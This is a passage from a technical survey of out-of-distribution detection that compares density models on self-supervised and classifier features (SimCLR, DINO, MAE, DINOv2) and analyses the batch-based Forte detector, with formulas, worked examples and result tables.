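|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Largest class score | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.553 | 0.507 |

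Most of the improvement over pixels seems to come from the encoder, since simple scores computed from the same network match or beat the diffusion likelihood. But semantic features alone are not enough. The kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each training point, scores 0.596 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 0.607 DiffPath achieves on the same near sets from pixels.

On ImageNet-200 the diffusion likelihood is close to chance, although a single Gaussian on the same features reaches 0.709. Järve and colleagues think their network may have been too small for 200 classes, but another of their scores, which uses the same type of diffusion model, reaches 0.809. For each of the classifier's five most probable classes, it measures how well the diffusion model estimates the noise when given that class, then checks how clearly one class gives the best estimate. This score is closer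 to a classifier's confidence than to a density, because it compares classes for the same image, so anything that affects them all equally doesn't change it.

### What the class labels contribute

The ResNet-18 was trained with the class labels of the ID images, but the pixel models were not. Moving from pixels to ResNet-18 features therefore changes the available information as well as the space in which density is modeled. Learning the label barely improves a pixel model's likelihood, whereas a classifier is trained only to predict it.

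Giving a pixel model the labels does not appear to be enough. When Fetaya and colleagues gave their Glow model a wrong label, its likelihoods hardly changed, although that experiment did not include new classes.

An older experiment gives some idea of how much the features depend on labels. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians to the features of classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and compared it with a PixelCNN trained on the images. One classifier had only 100 labels per class and learned from the remaining images without labels. The table gives AUROCs.

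| Density model | Labels used by the encoder | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN on pixels | no encoder | 0.202 | 0.821 |
| Mixture on DenseNet features | all | 0.957 | 0.968 |
| Mixture on Wide ResNet features | all | 0.814 | 0.850 |
| Mixture on Wide ResNet features | 100 per class | 0.725 | 0.679 |

With fewer labels, the Wide ResNet's features became much worse at detecting Tiny ImageNet, and the mixture did worse than the PixelCNN. The PixelCNN's score is surprisingly high for a near-OOD set and may partly reflect how the Tiny ImageNet images were shrunk. The training method changed along with the number of labels, so the labels may not account for the whole drop in the Wide ResNet's detection. A better classifier also doesn't always have better features for OOD detection. The DenseNet classified 72.7% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly and the Wide ResNet trained with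 all the labels 80.1%, yet the DenseNet's features detected both OOD sets better.

Kirichenko and colleagues used an EfficientNet trained without CIFAR-10's labels but on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, many of animals and vehicles. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments includes, would train an encoder on the CIFAR-10 images alone, without labels, and then fit the same type of density model to its features and to the pixels.

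*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits diffusion models to the features of several encoders, because nobody knows in advance what kind of shift a detector will meet, and so which encoders to use. It ranks each likelihood among those of ID images and bases the decision on the most anomalous rank.

### Whether a better fit detects better

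A better density model of pixels is not reliably a better detector, and evidence conflicts on whether the same is true for features. Ding and colleagues trained a series of diffusion models on features of ImageNet-1K images from DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, randomly varying the number of layers, learning rate and training length. The models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ImageNet images also detected OOD images better. Ding and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between fit and detection does not carry over to representation space.

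Li and colleagues found the opposite when they degraded their mixture of one Gaussian per ImageNet class. The features came from a ResNet-50 classifier, and all classes shared one covariance $\Sigma$, so one can write its shift towards the identity matrix $I$ as

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda I.$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture fits the ID data worse, but its AUROC rises steadily on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes from ImageNet-21K. At $\lambda = 1$, the score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

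A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose ID features come from a Gaussian with 2,000 independent directions. Fifty are broad (variance 1) and the other 1,950 are narrow (variance 0.01). A new class has the same variances, but its mean is shifted enough to raise the average squared Mahalanobis distance by 30. The table gives approximate AUROCs for the correct covariance and for the identity matrix.

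| Where the new class is displaced | Correct covariance | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Broad directions | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Narrow directions | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Using the identity matrix lowers the average log-likelihood of the ID data by about 3,500 nats. But the model detects a displacement in the broad directions much better, because random variation in the 1,950 narrow directions barely affects its score. If the new class is displaced in the narrow directions, that displacement barely affects the score either. So whether the worse-fitting model is the better detector depends on where the OOD data lie, which we can't determine from the ID data.

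The two experiments also made their models worse in different ways. A diffusion model that is too small or trained too briefly can be wrong anywhere in feature space, while Li and colleagues changed the relative weight of the directions and left the class means alone. Both results could therefore be correct without either showing how fit relates to detection in general. The OOD data also differed. Ding and colleagues' benchmark has three far sets and one near set, whereas ImageNet-OOD contains only new classes.

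Noise in the estimated covariance probably doesn't explain Li and colleagues' result. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studied similar corrections in a system that identifies a user's intent from a text message. The corrections helped when examples were scarce, but with 1,500 examples, about two for each of the 768 features, the ordinary estimate was already competitive. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, nearly 600 for each of the ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

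A more likely problem is that the features are not Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the norms of feature vectors vary within and between classes by much more than the fitted Gaussians allow, and that this makes the Mahalanobis distance a worse detector. Li and colleagues may have compared a poor model of the features with an even poorer one. Ding and colleagues' diffusion models don't assume a particular shape for the distribution, so a better fit could bring them closer to the true one.

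The type of encoder may matter too. Ding and colleagues' diffusion likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.952 on the features of a vision transformer trained with labels, compared with 0.925 for nearest neighbours. On a ResNet-50, it reached only 0.832, against 0.897 for nearest neighbours. They suggest that convolutional features are harder to model because there are more of them and because the network sets negative values to zero, which skews their distribution. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so the two conflicting results came from encoders on which density models behave differently.

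Järve and colleagues' results do not settle the matter. Early in training, their likelihood could not separate OOD images from ID test images, but after 2,000 passes through the data it could, which agrees with Ding and colleagues. They conclude that better density models detect better, with ImageNet-200 as the exception. However, a mixture of Gaussians, which should fit the training features at least as well as a single Gaussian, did worse on the near sets of all three benchmarks. Long training is not always necessary. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, trained a flow on ImageNet features for a single pass and detected textures with an AUROC of 0.982, though textures are a far set.

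The relative Mahalanobis distance uses only ID data to try to correct how directions are weighted. It takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the features. Directions unrelated to class contribute about equally to both distances, so they largely cancel, much as the background does in a likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues found that on ImageNet-OOD it improved on the ordinary distance for ResNets but made little difference, or did worse, for vision transformers. Irrelevant directions still hurt the transformers, however. When they used OOD images to choose which directions to keep, the ordinary distance improved on both kinds of network, and for the transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to a classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. A direct test would repeat Li and colleagues' change of covariance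 on DINOv2 features and Ding and colleagues' series of diffusion models on ResNet-50 features, with the same OOD images for both.

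## Masked reconstruction against invariance training: MAE, DINO and DINOv2

A classifier's encoder can discard pixel detail because the labels don't depend on it. Self-supervised training has no labels, so what the encoder keeps depends on the training task. An encoder trained to match altered copies of a photograph does best by discarding whatever the alterations change, while one trained to fill in missing pixels has to keep colour and texture.

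### Two views of one image

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to match altered copies. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. It works on a batch of $N$ images:

1. Make two views of each image by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it.
2. Run every view through the encoder, then through a small extra network called the projection head, to get a list of numbers $z$.
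3. Adjust both networks to lower the contrastive loss.

For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch. The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

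With a batch of 4,096 images, the loss compares each view with its partner and with 8,190 views of other images. Suppose those 8,190 all have similarity 0 and $\tau$ is 0.1. If the partner has similarity 1, the loss is 0.32. If the encoder responds to colour, so that recolouring the partner lowers its similarity to 0.5, the loss rises to 4.03. If the encoder gave every image the same features, the loss would be 9.01. The encoder therefore has to ignore the alterations but keep enough information to tell thousands of images apart.

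Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. If cropping were the only alteration, the encoder could match views by colour without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours as well removes this shortcut.

Even then, the encoder keeps some of the information that the alterations change. Chen and colleagues added rotation to the alterations and trained small networks to predict which of four angles had been used. The networks were correct 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's own features, but 25.6% of the time, about chance, when given the output of the projection head. The loss acts directly on the projection head, which users normally discard after training.

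### A student and a teacher

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which doesn't need to compare different images. It trains two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. Each outputs a probability distribution, $P_s$ or $P_t$, over $K$ categories that have no predefined meaning. DINO takes two large crops of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and several small ones, and trains the student to minimise

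$$\sum_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}} \; \sum_{\substack{x' \in V \\ x' \ne x}} \left[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k\right],$$

where $V$ is the set of all the crops. The teacher receives only the large crops, so the student has to predict from a small part of the picture what the teacher outputs for most of it. Training also changes the crops' colours and blurs them.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, which is why the method is called self-distillation. The loss trains only the student. It could still be low if both networks gave the same output for every image. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs so that no one category dominates, and sharpens the result so that the categories don't all become equally likely.

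The resulting features group images by content. Using a base-size DINO encoder trained without labels, Caron and colleagues correctly classified 76.1% of ImageNet images from the labels of their nearest neighbours in feature space. The features also keep the layout of a scene. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), object outlines taken from DINO's attention maps had a 45.9% overlap with the true outlines, compared with 27.3% for a network trained with labels.

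*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) calls DINOv2 the direct successor of DINO. DINOv2 trained on about 142 million images, compared with 1.2 million for DINO. It also hides image patches from the student, which has to predict the teacher's features for those patches rather than their pixels.

### Predicting the missing pixels

The masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced, does have to predict pixels. It cuts an image into patches and hides 75% of them. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden ones. The loss is the squared error on the set $M$ of hidden patches,

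$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert x_i - \hat x_i \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of a patch and $\hat x_i$ the predicted ones. A prediction with the right object in the wrong colour has a high loss, so the encoder cannot ignore colour. Colour distortion, which SimCLR needs, slightly hurt MAE. It lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on MAE's features from 73.5% to 71.9%.

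He and colleagues hid most of each image because a single missing patch is easy to guess from its neighbours, and this kind of local prediction also dominates the likelihood of flows. Raising the share of hidden patches to 75% increased the linear classifier's accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. MAE does learn about objects, since the whole network reached 84.9% accuracy after further training with labels, compared with 82.5% for one trained with labels from the start. But much of that knowledge is hard to read directly from the features, which OOD detectors normally use unchanged.

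Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, explain why reconstruction has this effect. Suppose a linear autoencoder may keep only $K$ numbers per image. To minimise its squared error, it keeps the $K$ directions in which the pixels vary most, and the remaining error is

$$\sum_{i > K} \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. A direction with little variance barely affects the error, even if it separates cats from dogs.

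Pixel variance is a poor guide to which directions are useful for classification. A small classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet was 45% accurate when the images were filtered to keep only the top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% accurate when they were filtered to keep only the bottom directions, which hold 20%. Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to useful features, since autoencoders with the same error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on ten ImageNet classes.

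Balestriero and LeCun also prove that hiding parts of an image can reduce this mismatch, but adding Gaussian noise, as diffusion models do, cannot. Their proof is about autoencoder features, so it doesn't directly explain why diffusion likelihoods fail.

### Contrastive features as detectors in 2020

Researchers tried contrastive features for OOD detection within months of SimCLR. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop classifiers from ignoring properties that don't separate the known classes. A model trained contrastively has to distinguish every image from every other, so it should keep more of these properties.

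They first trained a network with the contrastive loss alone, then added an ordinary classification loss. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features and flagged images that were improbable under all of them. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain, makes the features of each class cluster more tightly. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
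|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.811 | 0.639 |
| Labels with smoothing | 0.908 | 0.741 |
| Labels and contrastive loss | 0.909 | 0.721 |
| All three | 0.929 | 0.783 |

Label smoothing alone helped about as much as contrastive training, and adding the contrastive loss to it gained only 2.1 points in one direction and 4.2 in the other. Contrastive training helped most with images easily confused with CIFAR-10 classes, but the network still failed to separate many pickup trucks and buses from the cars and lorries it was trained on.

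Because Winkens and colleagues used labels, their result doesn't show what contrastive features can do without them. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 images alone, without labels. Their basic score is

$$S(x) = -\max_m \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big)\,\lVert z(x)\rVert,$$

where $x_m$ are the training images. An image is suspicious if no training image has similar features or if its own features are small, because contrastive training tends to enlarge the features of familiar images.

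CSI also makes rotated copies of each training image and treats them as different images, so the copies in effect serve as OOD examples. A second task is to predict each copy's rotation, and the full score combines both tasks over all four rotations. CSI had an AUROC of 0.892 on CIFAR-100 and 0.998 on SVHN. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, no pixel-level diffusion detector exceeded 0.615 on CIFAR-100.

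Good near-OOD detection on this pair therefore requires neither labels nor extra images. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of replacing pixels with features, but CSI doesn't fit a density model, so the score changes too. CSI also relies on human knowledge about which alterations matter. To measure how much this knowledge contributes, Tack and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine as OOD data. The table gives average AUROCs.

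| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.879 |
| SimCLR without cropping | 0.557 |
| SimCLR without colour jitter | 0.788 |
| SimCLR with rotation as a further alteration to ignore | 0.765 |
| CSI, with rotated copies as different images | 0.943 |

Training the encoder to ignore rotation lowers the score, while training it to recognise rotation raises the score. Yet linear classifiers on SimCLR and CSI features were almost equally accurate in a separate test on all of CIFAR-10 (90.5% and 90.2%). Two sets of features can therefore be about equally useful for recognising known classes but differ in how useful they are for detecting new ones.

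The best alterations also depend on the data. For photographs of textures, which look much the same at any angle, treating rotated copies as different made detection worse than with plain SimCLR, while treating noisy copies as different made it better.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection from Semantic Similarity Scores* (Rafiee, Gholamipoor and Kollmann, 2020) reports AUROCs close to 1 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 without labels, far above the 0.783 of Winkens and colleagues. Its encoder uses the same image alterations as SimCLR, so most of the gain would have to come from a second network that predicts whether two images are close in meaning. Järve and colleagues' density model of classifier features reached only 0.731 on the same pair in 2025.

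### One density model, three encoders

In 2025, Ding and colleagues compared masked reconstruction with invariance training directly. They fitted the same kind of diffusion model to features from MAE, DINO and DINOv2, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The table gives AUROCs for four OOD sets, of which only ImageNet-O is near-OOD.

| Encoder | ImageNet-O | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | Average |
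|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.664 | 0.582 | 0.891 | 0.414 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.966 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.860 | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.932 |

MAE and DINO are vision transformers of the same size, both trained on ImageNet-1K without labels, and both produce 768 features per image. The gap of 0.234 between their averages therefore cannot come from the architecture or the training images. This gap is the best evidence that the training task matters. The choice of score made much less difference, since scoring by distance to nearest neighbours still gave averages of 0.666 on MAE's features and 0.873 on DINO's.

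Part of the gap might come from how MAE's features were extracted. Ding and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged the features over all patches or took them from a single summary token. MAE's loss applies only to individual patches, while DINO's applies to a summary of the whole image, so using the summary token could put MAE at a disadvantage.

The further gain from DINO to DINOv2 is harder to interpret because DINOv2 had a different training task and over a hundred times as many training images, which may have included many of the classes that count as OOD here. Even with DINOv2, the FPR95 on ImageNet-O was 63.3%, so near-OOD detection was far from solved.

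Self-supervision is not an advantage in itself. Two encoders with DINO's architecture but trained with labels averaged 0.952 and 0.829, the first well above DINO and the second below it.

MAE detects textures well, but its AUROC on iNaturalist, here a far set of plant photographs, is below chance and lower than on the near set, although far sets are usually easier. Nearest neighbours on MAE's features also scored below 0.5 on iNaturalist, so the density model is not the main problem. Perhaps many of these photographs have colours and backgrounds that are common in ImageNet. In contrast, the denoising loss of the Diffusion Transformer that Li and colleagues tested worked reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on textures. Sensitivity to visual detail therefore does not determine which images a detector will miss.

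### Differences that an encoder misses

DINO's features do much worse on images of human tissue. Ding and colleagues tested them on PatchCamelyon, a collection of small microscope images of lymph-node tissue. They used the tumour-free images as ID data and the images with tumours as OOD data, and again modelled the features with a diffusion model. All three encoders in the table are self-supervised.

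| Encoder | Training images | Features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Everyday photographs (ImageNet-1K) | 768 | 0.613 |
| Pathology-SSL | Tissue images | 384 | 0.815 |
| Uni | Tissue images | 1,024 | 0.894 |

Uni is a larger network than DINO, but Pathology-SSL is smaller than DINO and still does much better, so size can't be the main reason. The training images are a more likely reason. DINO was trained to tell everyday photographs apart, which requires features for objects and scenes but hardly requires features for distinguishing the arrangements of cells that make up tissue images.

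"Semantic" therefore has no meaning that suits every task. The features an encoder treats as content depend on which images it had to tell apart during training and which changes it had to ignore. Rafiee and colleagues give the example of training data that contain only white swans. Whether a black swan then counts as OOD depends on whether the alterations used in training include changes of colour. Colour may be the main clue for a detector of bird species, but it is a distraction for a detector that should flag anything other than a swan.

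If an encoder $h$ ignores a change $t$ completely, no score on its features can recover the difference. Then $h(t(x)) = h(x)$ for every image, so

$$S\big(h(t(x))\big) = S\big(h(x)\big)$$

for any score $S$. If the OOD data are the ID images after this change, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, however good the density model is. Real encoders rarely reach this extreme, as the rotation test with SimCLR's features showed, but a difference that survives only faintly can still get lost among larger ones.

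Pixel models can be better at finding such differences. Bomatter and colleagues' SITN, for example, easily detected JPEG compression. Winkens and colleagues argue that features should also respond to the camera and lighting, because in some applications an unfamiliar imaging process should count as OOD. A hospital might want to detect both a new disease and a faulty scanner, and one set of invariances may not serve both purposes.

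The choice of encoder still strongly affects detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared scores on twelve large pretrained encoders, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five OOD sets, including SSB-Hard and NINCO. The nearest-neighbour score's average FPR95 ranged from 30.1% to 50.0% across encoders. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to which encoder would detect best, even when accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

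Janiak and colleagues found a better guide that needs only ID data. They multiply the local intrinsic dimension of the features by the rate at which within-class variance falls from one direction to the next. Encoders with a lower product tended to detect OOD inputs better with Mahalanobis distances. This could help someone choose an encoder for ordinary photographs, but the product describes only how the ID features are arranged, so an encoder could have a low product on healthy tissue and still give tumours almost identical features.

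## Forte: typicality measured in self-supervised features

In October 2024, Ganguly and colleagues tested their hypothesis with Forte, a detector that estimates typicality from the features of pretrained encoders. Like DoSE, it checks whether several statistics of an image have values common among ID images. DoSE takes its statistics from a generative model of pixels, while Forte counts an image's neighbours in feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Forte had an AUROC of 0.976 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.569 for DoSE.

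Forte differs from DoSE in several ways besides using features instead of pixels. Its encoders were trained on far more images than DoSE's pixel model was. Forte also compares each test image with the other test images as well as with the training data.

### Counting neighbours

Forte works as follows:

1. Run every image through three pretrained encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN. The last of these learned to give a partly masked image similar features to another view of the same image.
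2. Divide the ID images into three parts: a reference set, a practice batch that stands in for test images, and a held-out part for the final evaluation.
3. For each image in the practice batch, compute four statistics in each encoder's feature space. With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers per image.
4. Fit a model to these lists of numbers. Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians, a kernel density estimate and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data.
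5. Compute the same numbers for the test images and flag those that the model finds improbable.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the features of the reference images and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ those of the batch. Each reference point $x_i$ has a radius $r_i$, its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Each batch point $y_j$ has a radius $s_j$, its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other batch points. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the statistics are

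$$\text{precision}_j = \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_i \text{ for some } i\big], \qquad \text{density}_j = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_i\big],$$

$$\text{recall}_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le s_j\big], \qquad \text{coverage}_j = \mathbb{1}\big[\min_i \lVert y_j - x_i\rVert < s_j\big].$$

Precision and density depend on how many balls around reference points contain the test image. Recall and coverage depend on how many reference points lie in a ball around the test image, and the size of that ball depends on the rest of the batch.

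For a small example, let $k = 1$ and let the reference points be the corners of a square, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Each corner's nearest neighbour is 1 away, so every $r_i$ is 1. The batch contains two ID images at $(0.5, 0.2)$ and $(0.5, 0.9)$ and two OOD images at $(4, 0)$ and $(4, 0.5)$.

The ID image at $(0.5, 0.2)$ is 0.54 from the two lower corners and 0.94 from the two upper ones. It is inside all four reference balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is $4/(1 \times 4) = 1$. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is the other ID image, 0.7 away. A ball of that radius around the image contains the two lower corners, so recall is $2/4 = 0.5$ and coverage is 1.

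The OOD image at $(4, 0)$ is at least 3 from every corner, so its precision and density are 0. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is the other OOD image, 0.5 away. A ball of that radius around it contains no corners, so its recall and coverage are also 0.

Ganguly and colleagues adapted these statistics from work on evaluating image generators, where the statistics describe whole datasets. In the original version, which *RODEO* (2025) restates, coverage is the share of reference balls that contain at least one test point. Forte puts the ball around the test image, which makes its statistics partly redundant. Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero and, apart from ties, coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero. Six of the twelve numbers therefore contain all the information, though the other six may help the fitted model separate zeros from small values.

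### The scores

The table gives results for Forte with a mixture of Gaussians, averaged over ten random seeds. FPR95 here is the share of ID images that Forte rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. The last column gives the best AUROC that Ganguly and colleagues list for another method, which is DoSE on CIFAR-10 and a linear classifier on DINOv2 features, using the largest class score, on ImageNet-1K.

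| ID data | Other data | Forte, AUROC | Forte, FPR95 | Other method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.976 | 9.7% | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.995 | 0.0% | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-Hard | 0.950 | 22.3% | 0.773 |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 0.983 | 5.2% | 0.884 |
| ImageNet-1K | OpenImage-O | 0.967 | 11.8% | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | 0.936 | 20.7% | none |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | 0.823 | 42.6% | none |
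| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-V2 | 0.593 | 90.4% | none |

The SSB-Hard score is suspiciously high. If 41.6% of the images contain a familiar object, as Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated from a sample, Forte would need an AUROC of 0.88 on those images to reach 0.950 overall, even if it separated all the others perfectly. Forte must therefore be responding to something other than the absence of familiar objects. Its score of 0.983 on the cleaner NINCO set is better evidence that it can detect near-OOD images.

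The last three sets contain only ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Ganguly and colleagues present the high scores on these sets as a strength. These scores are false alarms by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, who count a blurry dog as still a dog. Forte separates ImageNet-R from ImageNet almost as well as it separates SSB-Hard, so a high score doesn't show that an image contains a new kind of object.

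ImageNet-V2 is a second test set that other researchers collected years later by following ImageNet's original procedure. Forte barely distinguishes it from ImageNet, so Forte does not react strongly to every change in the source of the photographs. The CIFAR-100 result is also hard to explain by style, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ mainly in what they show. That result is the best evidence in the table that Forte responds to content.

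### What the rest of the batch gives away

Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, which compares one collection of data with another. With only precision and density, it would be a single-sample test. They don't consider the two-sample comparison a problem, because test data in benchmarks and in production are usually a mixture of ID and OOD images. They specify in their conference slides that Forte computes its test statistics on the mixture.

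A batch can help a great deal in detecting near-OOD images. To see this, we can keep the square of reference points and the two ID images but replace the distant OOD pair with a single OOD image at $(1.5, 0.5)$, just outside the square. We then add a second OOD image next to it, at $(1.5, 0.6)$.

| Statistic | ID image at (0.5, 0.2) | OOD image at (1.5, 0.5), alone | The same OOD image with its neighbour |
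|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the batch contains only one OOD image, that image has the same recall and coverage as the ID image. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is an ID image 1.04 away, so the ball around it is large enough to contain two reference points. When the second OOD image joins the batch, the radius shrinks to 0.1 and the ball no longer contains any reference points, so the same image looks much more suspicious.

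Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, a later paper that applies Forte to text, derive a formula that explains this effect. In large samples, the share of the reference distribution inside the ball around $y$ is about $k/n$ times the ratio of the reference density to the batch density. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the batch is OOD. With $p$ for the ID density and $q$ for the OOD density, the expected recall is then

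$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{p(y)}{(1-\pi)\,p(y)+\pi\, q(y)} = \frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\pi+\pi\, r(y)}, \qquad r(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Li and colleagues say a detector should rank images by this ratio, $r$. Forte gets some information about $r$ from the test batch without needing to know which images are OOD.

How much recall helps depends on what fraction of the batch is OOD. In a region of feature space where OOD images are nine times as dense as ID images, the expected recall is $0.2k/n$ if half the batch is OOD, a tenth of the $2k/n$ expected in a region with no OOD images. If only 1% of the batch is OOD, the two values are about $0.93k/n$ and $1.01k/n$, which would be very hard to tell apart for a single image. Detecting OOD images by recall is therefore much easier on a benchmark with thousands of them than in a hospital that receives one unusual scan a week.

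The batch may also explain the SSB-Hard score. That set has 50 images per category on average, so a rainbow lorikeet in the batch may have dozens of other rainbow lorikeets nearby. These neighbors can make the ball around it small even though ImageNet-1K has a lorikeet class.

The same mechanism can cause false alarms. If every image in a batch shows a horse, horse images are ten times as dense in the batch as in CIFAR-10, and their expected recall falls to a tenth of its usual value. By this measure, ordinary horse images would look more suspicious than the OOD images in the half-and-half batch above. A camera that sends many similar frames in a row could produce a single-class batch like this.

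Recall also depends on batch size, since the expected recall of an ID image in an all-ID batch is $k/n$. If the practice batch has 10,000 images and the user submits 100, recall will be about a hundred times higher than the values the model was fitted to. A user who submits one image cannot compute $s_j$. Measuring $s_j$ among the reference points instead doesn't help, because the ball around any image then contains exactly $k$ of them. Recall would be $k/m$ and coverage 1 for every image, ID or OOD. Ganguly and colleagues define $s_j$ this way in the theorem meant to justify Forte, but their algorithm measures it within the batch, so the theorem doesn't explain why recall and coverage work.

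*Trust The Typical* includes the comparison that the image experiments lack. It uses harmless text prompts as reference data, three text models as encoders, and toxic or otherwise harmful prompts as OOD data. The table gives the range over four benchmarks.

| Statistics | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and density (single-sample) | 0.949–0.967 | 20.8–34.9% |
| Recall and coverage (two-sample) | 0.985–0.999 | 0.1–3.9% |
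| All four | 0.997–1.000 | 0.1–1.6% |

Precision and density alone detect most harmful prompts, so the method doesn't depend entirely on the batch. But without the batch, the detector wrongly flags at least 20% of harmless prompts, compared with at most 1.6% when it uses all four statistics. Harmful and harmless prompts may be easier to separate than CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, in which case single-sample Forte would do worse on images.

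Batch access also makes the comparison with other detectors uneven. DoSE and the ImageNet detectors in the first table score each image separately, and Ganguly and colleagues used the typicality test in its single-image form. Using batches would probably not have helped that test much, because it rarely detects CIFAR-100 even in large batches.

There appears to be no independent replication of Forte on images. Barkley and colleagues leave it out of their 2026 comparison, but their own Mahalanobis detector reaches 0.970 on CIFAR-100 without labels. That detector tests one image at a time and uses the newer encoder DINOv3, so a score like Forte's on this pair doesn't require a batch, though it may have with the encoders Forte used.

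### Which encoder, and which training data

Ganguly and colleagues compared encoders using ten ImageNet vehicle classes as the ID data, including ambulances, jeeps and sports cars. The near-OOD data were other vehicles, such as fire engines, tow trucks and police vans, and the far-OOD data were cats, including tabbies and tigers. Every encoder detected the cats with an AUROC above 0.99. The table gives the near-OOD results.

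| Encoders | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-MSN | 0.826 | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.870 | 79.3% |
| CLIP | 0.888 | 61.0% |
| DINOv2 and ViT-MSN | 0.887 | 31.7% |
| CLIP and ViT-MSN | 0.900 | 30.8% |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 0.914 | 26.9% |
| All three | 0.912 | 28.9% |

Combining encoders raises the AUROC only slightly but cuts false alarms by about half or more. This may be because each encoder places some unfamiliar vehicles among the familiar ones, and a second encoder detects many that the first one misses. Adding a third encoder to CLIP and DINOv2 doesn't improve the results here.

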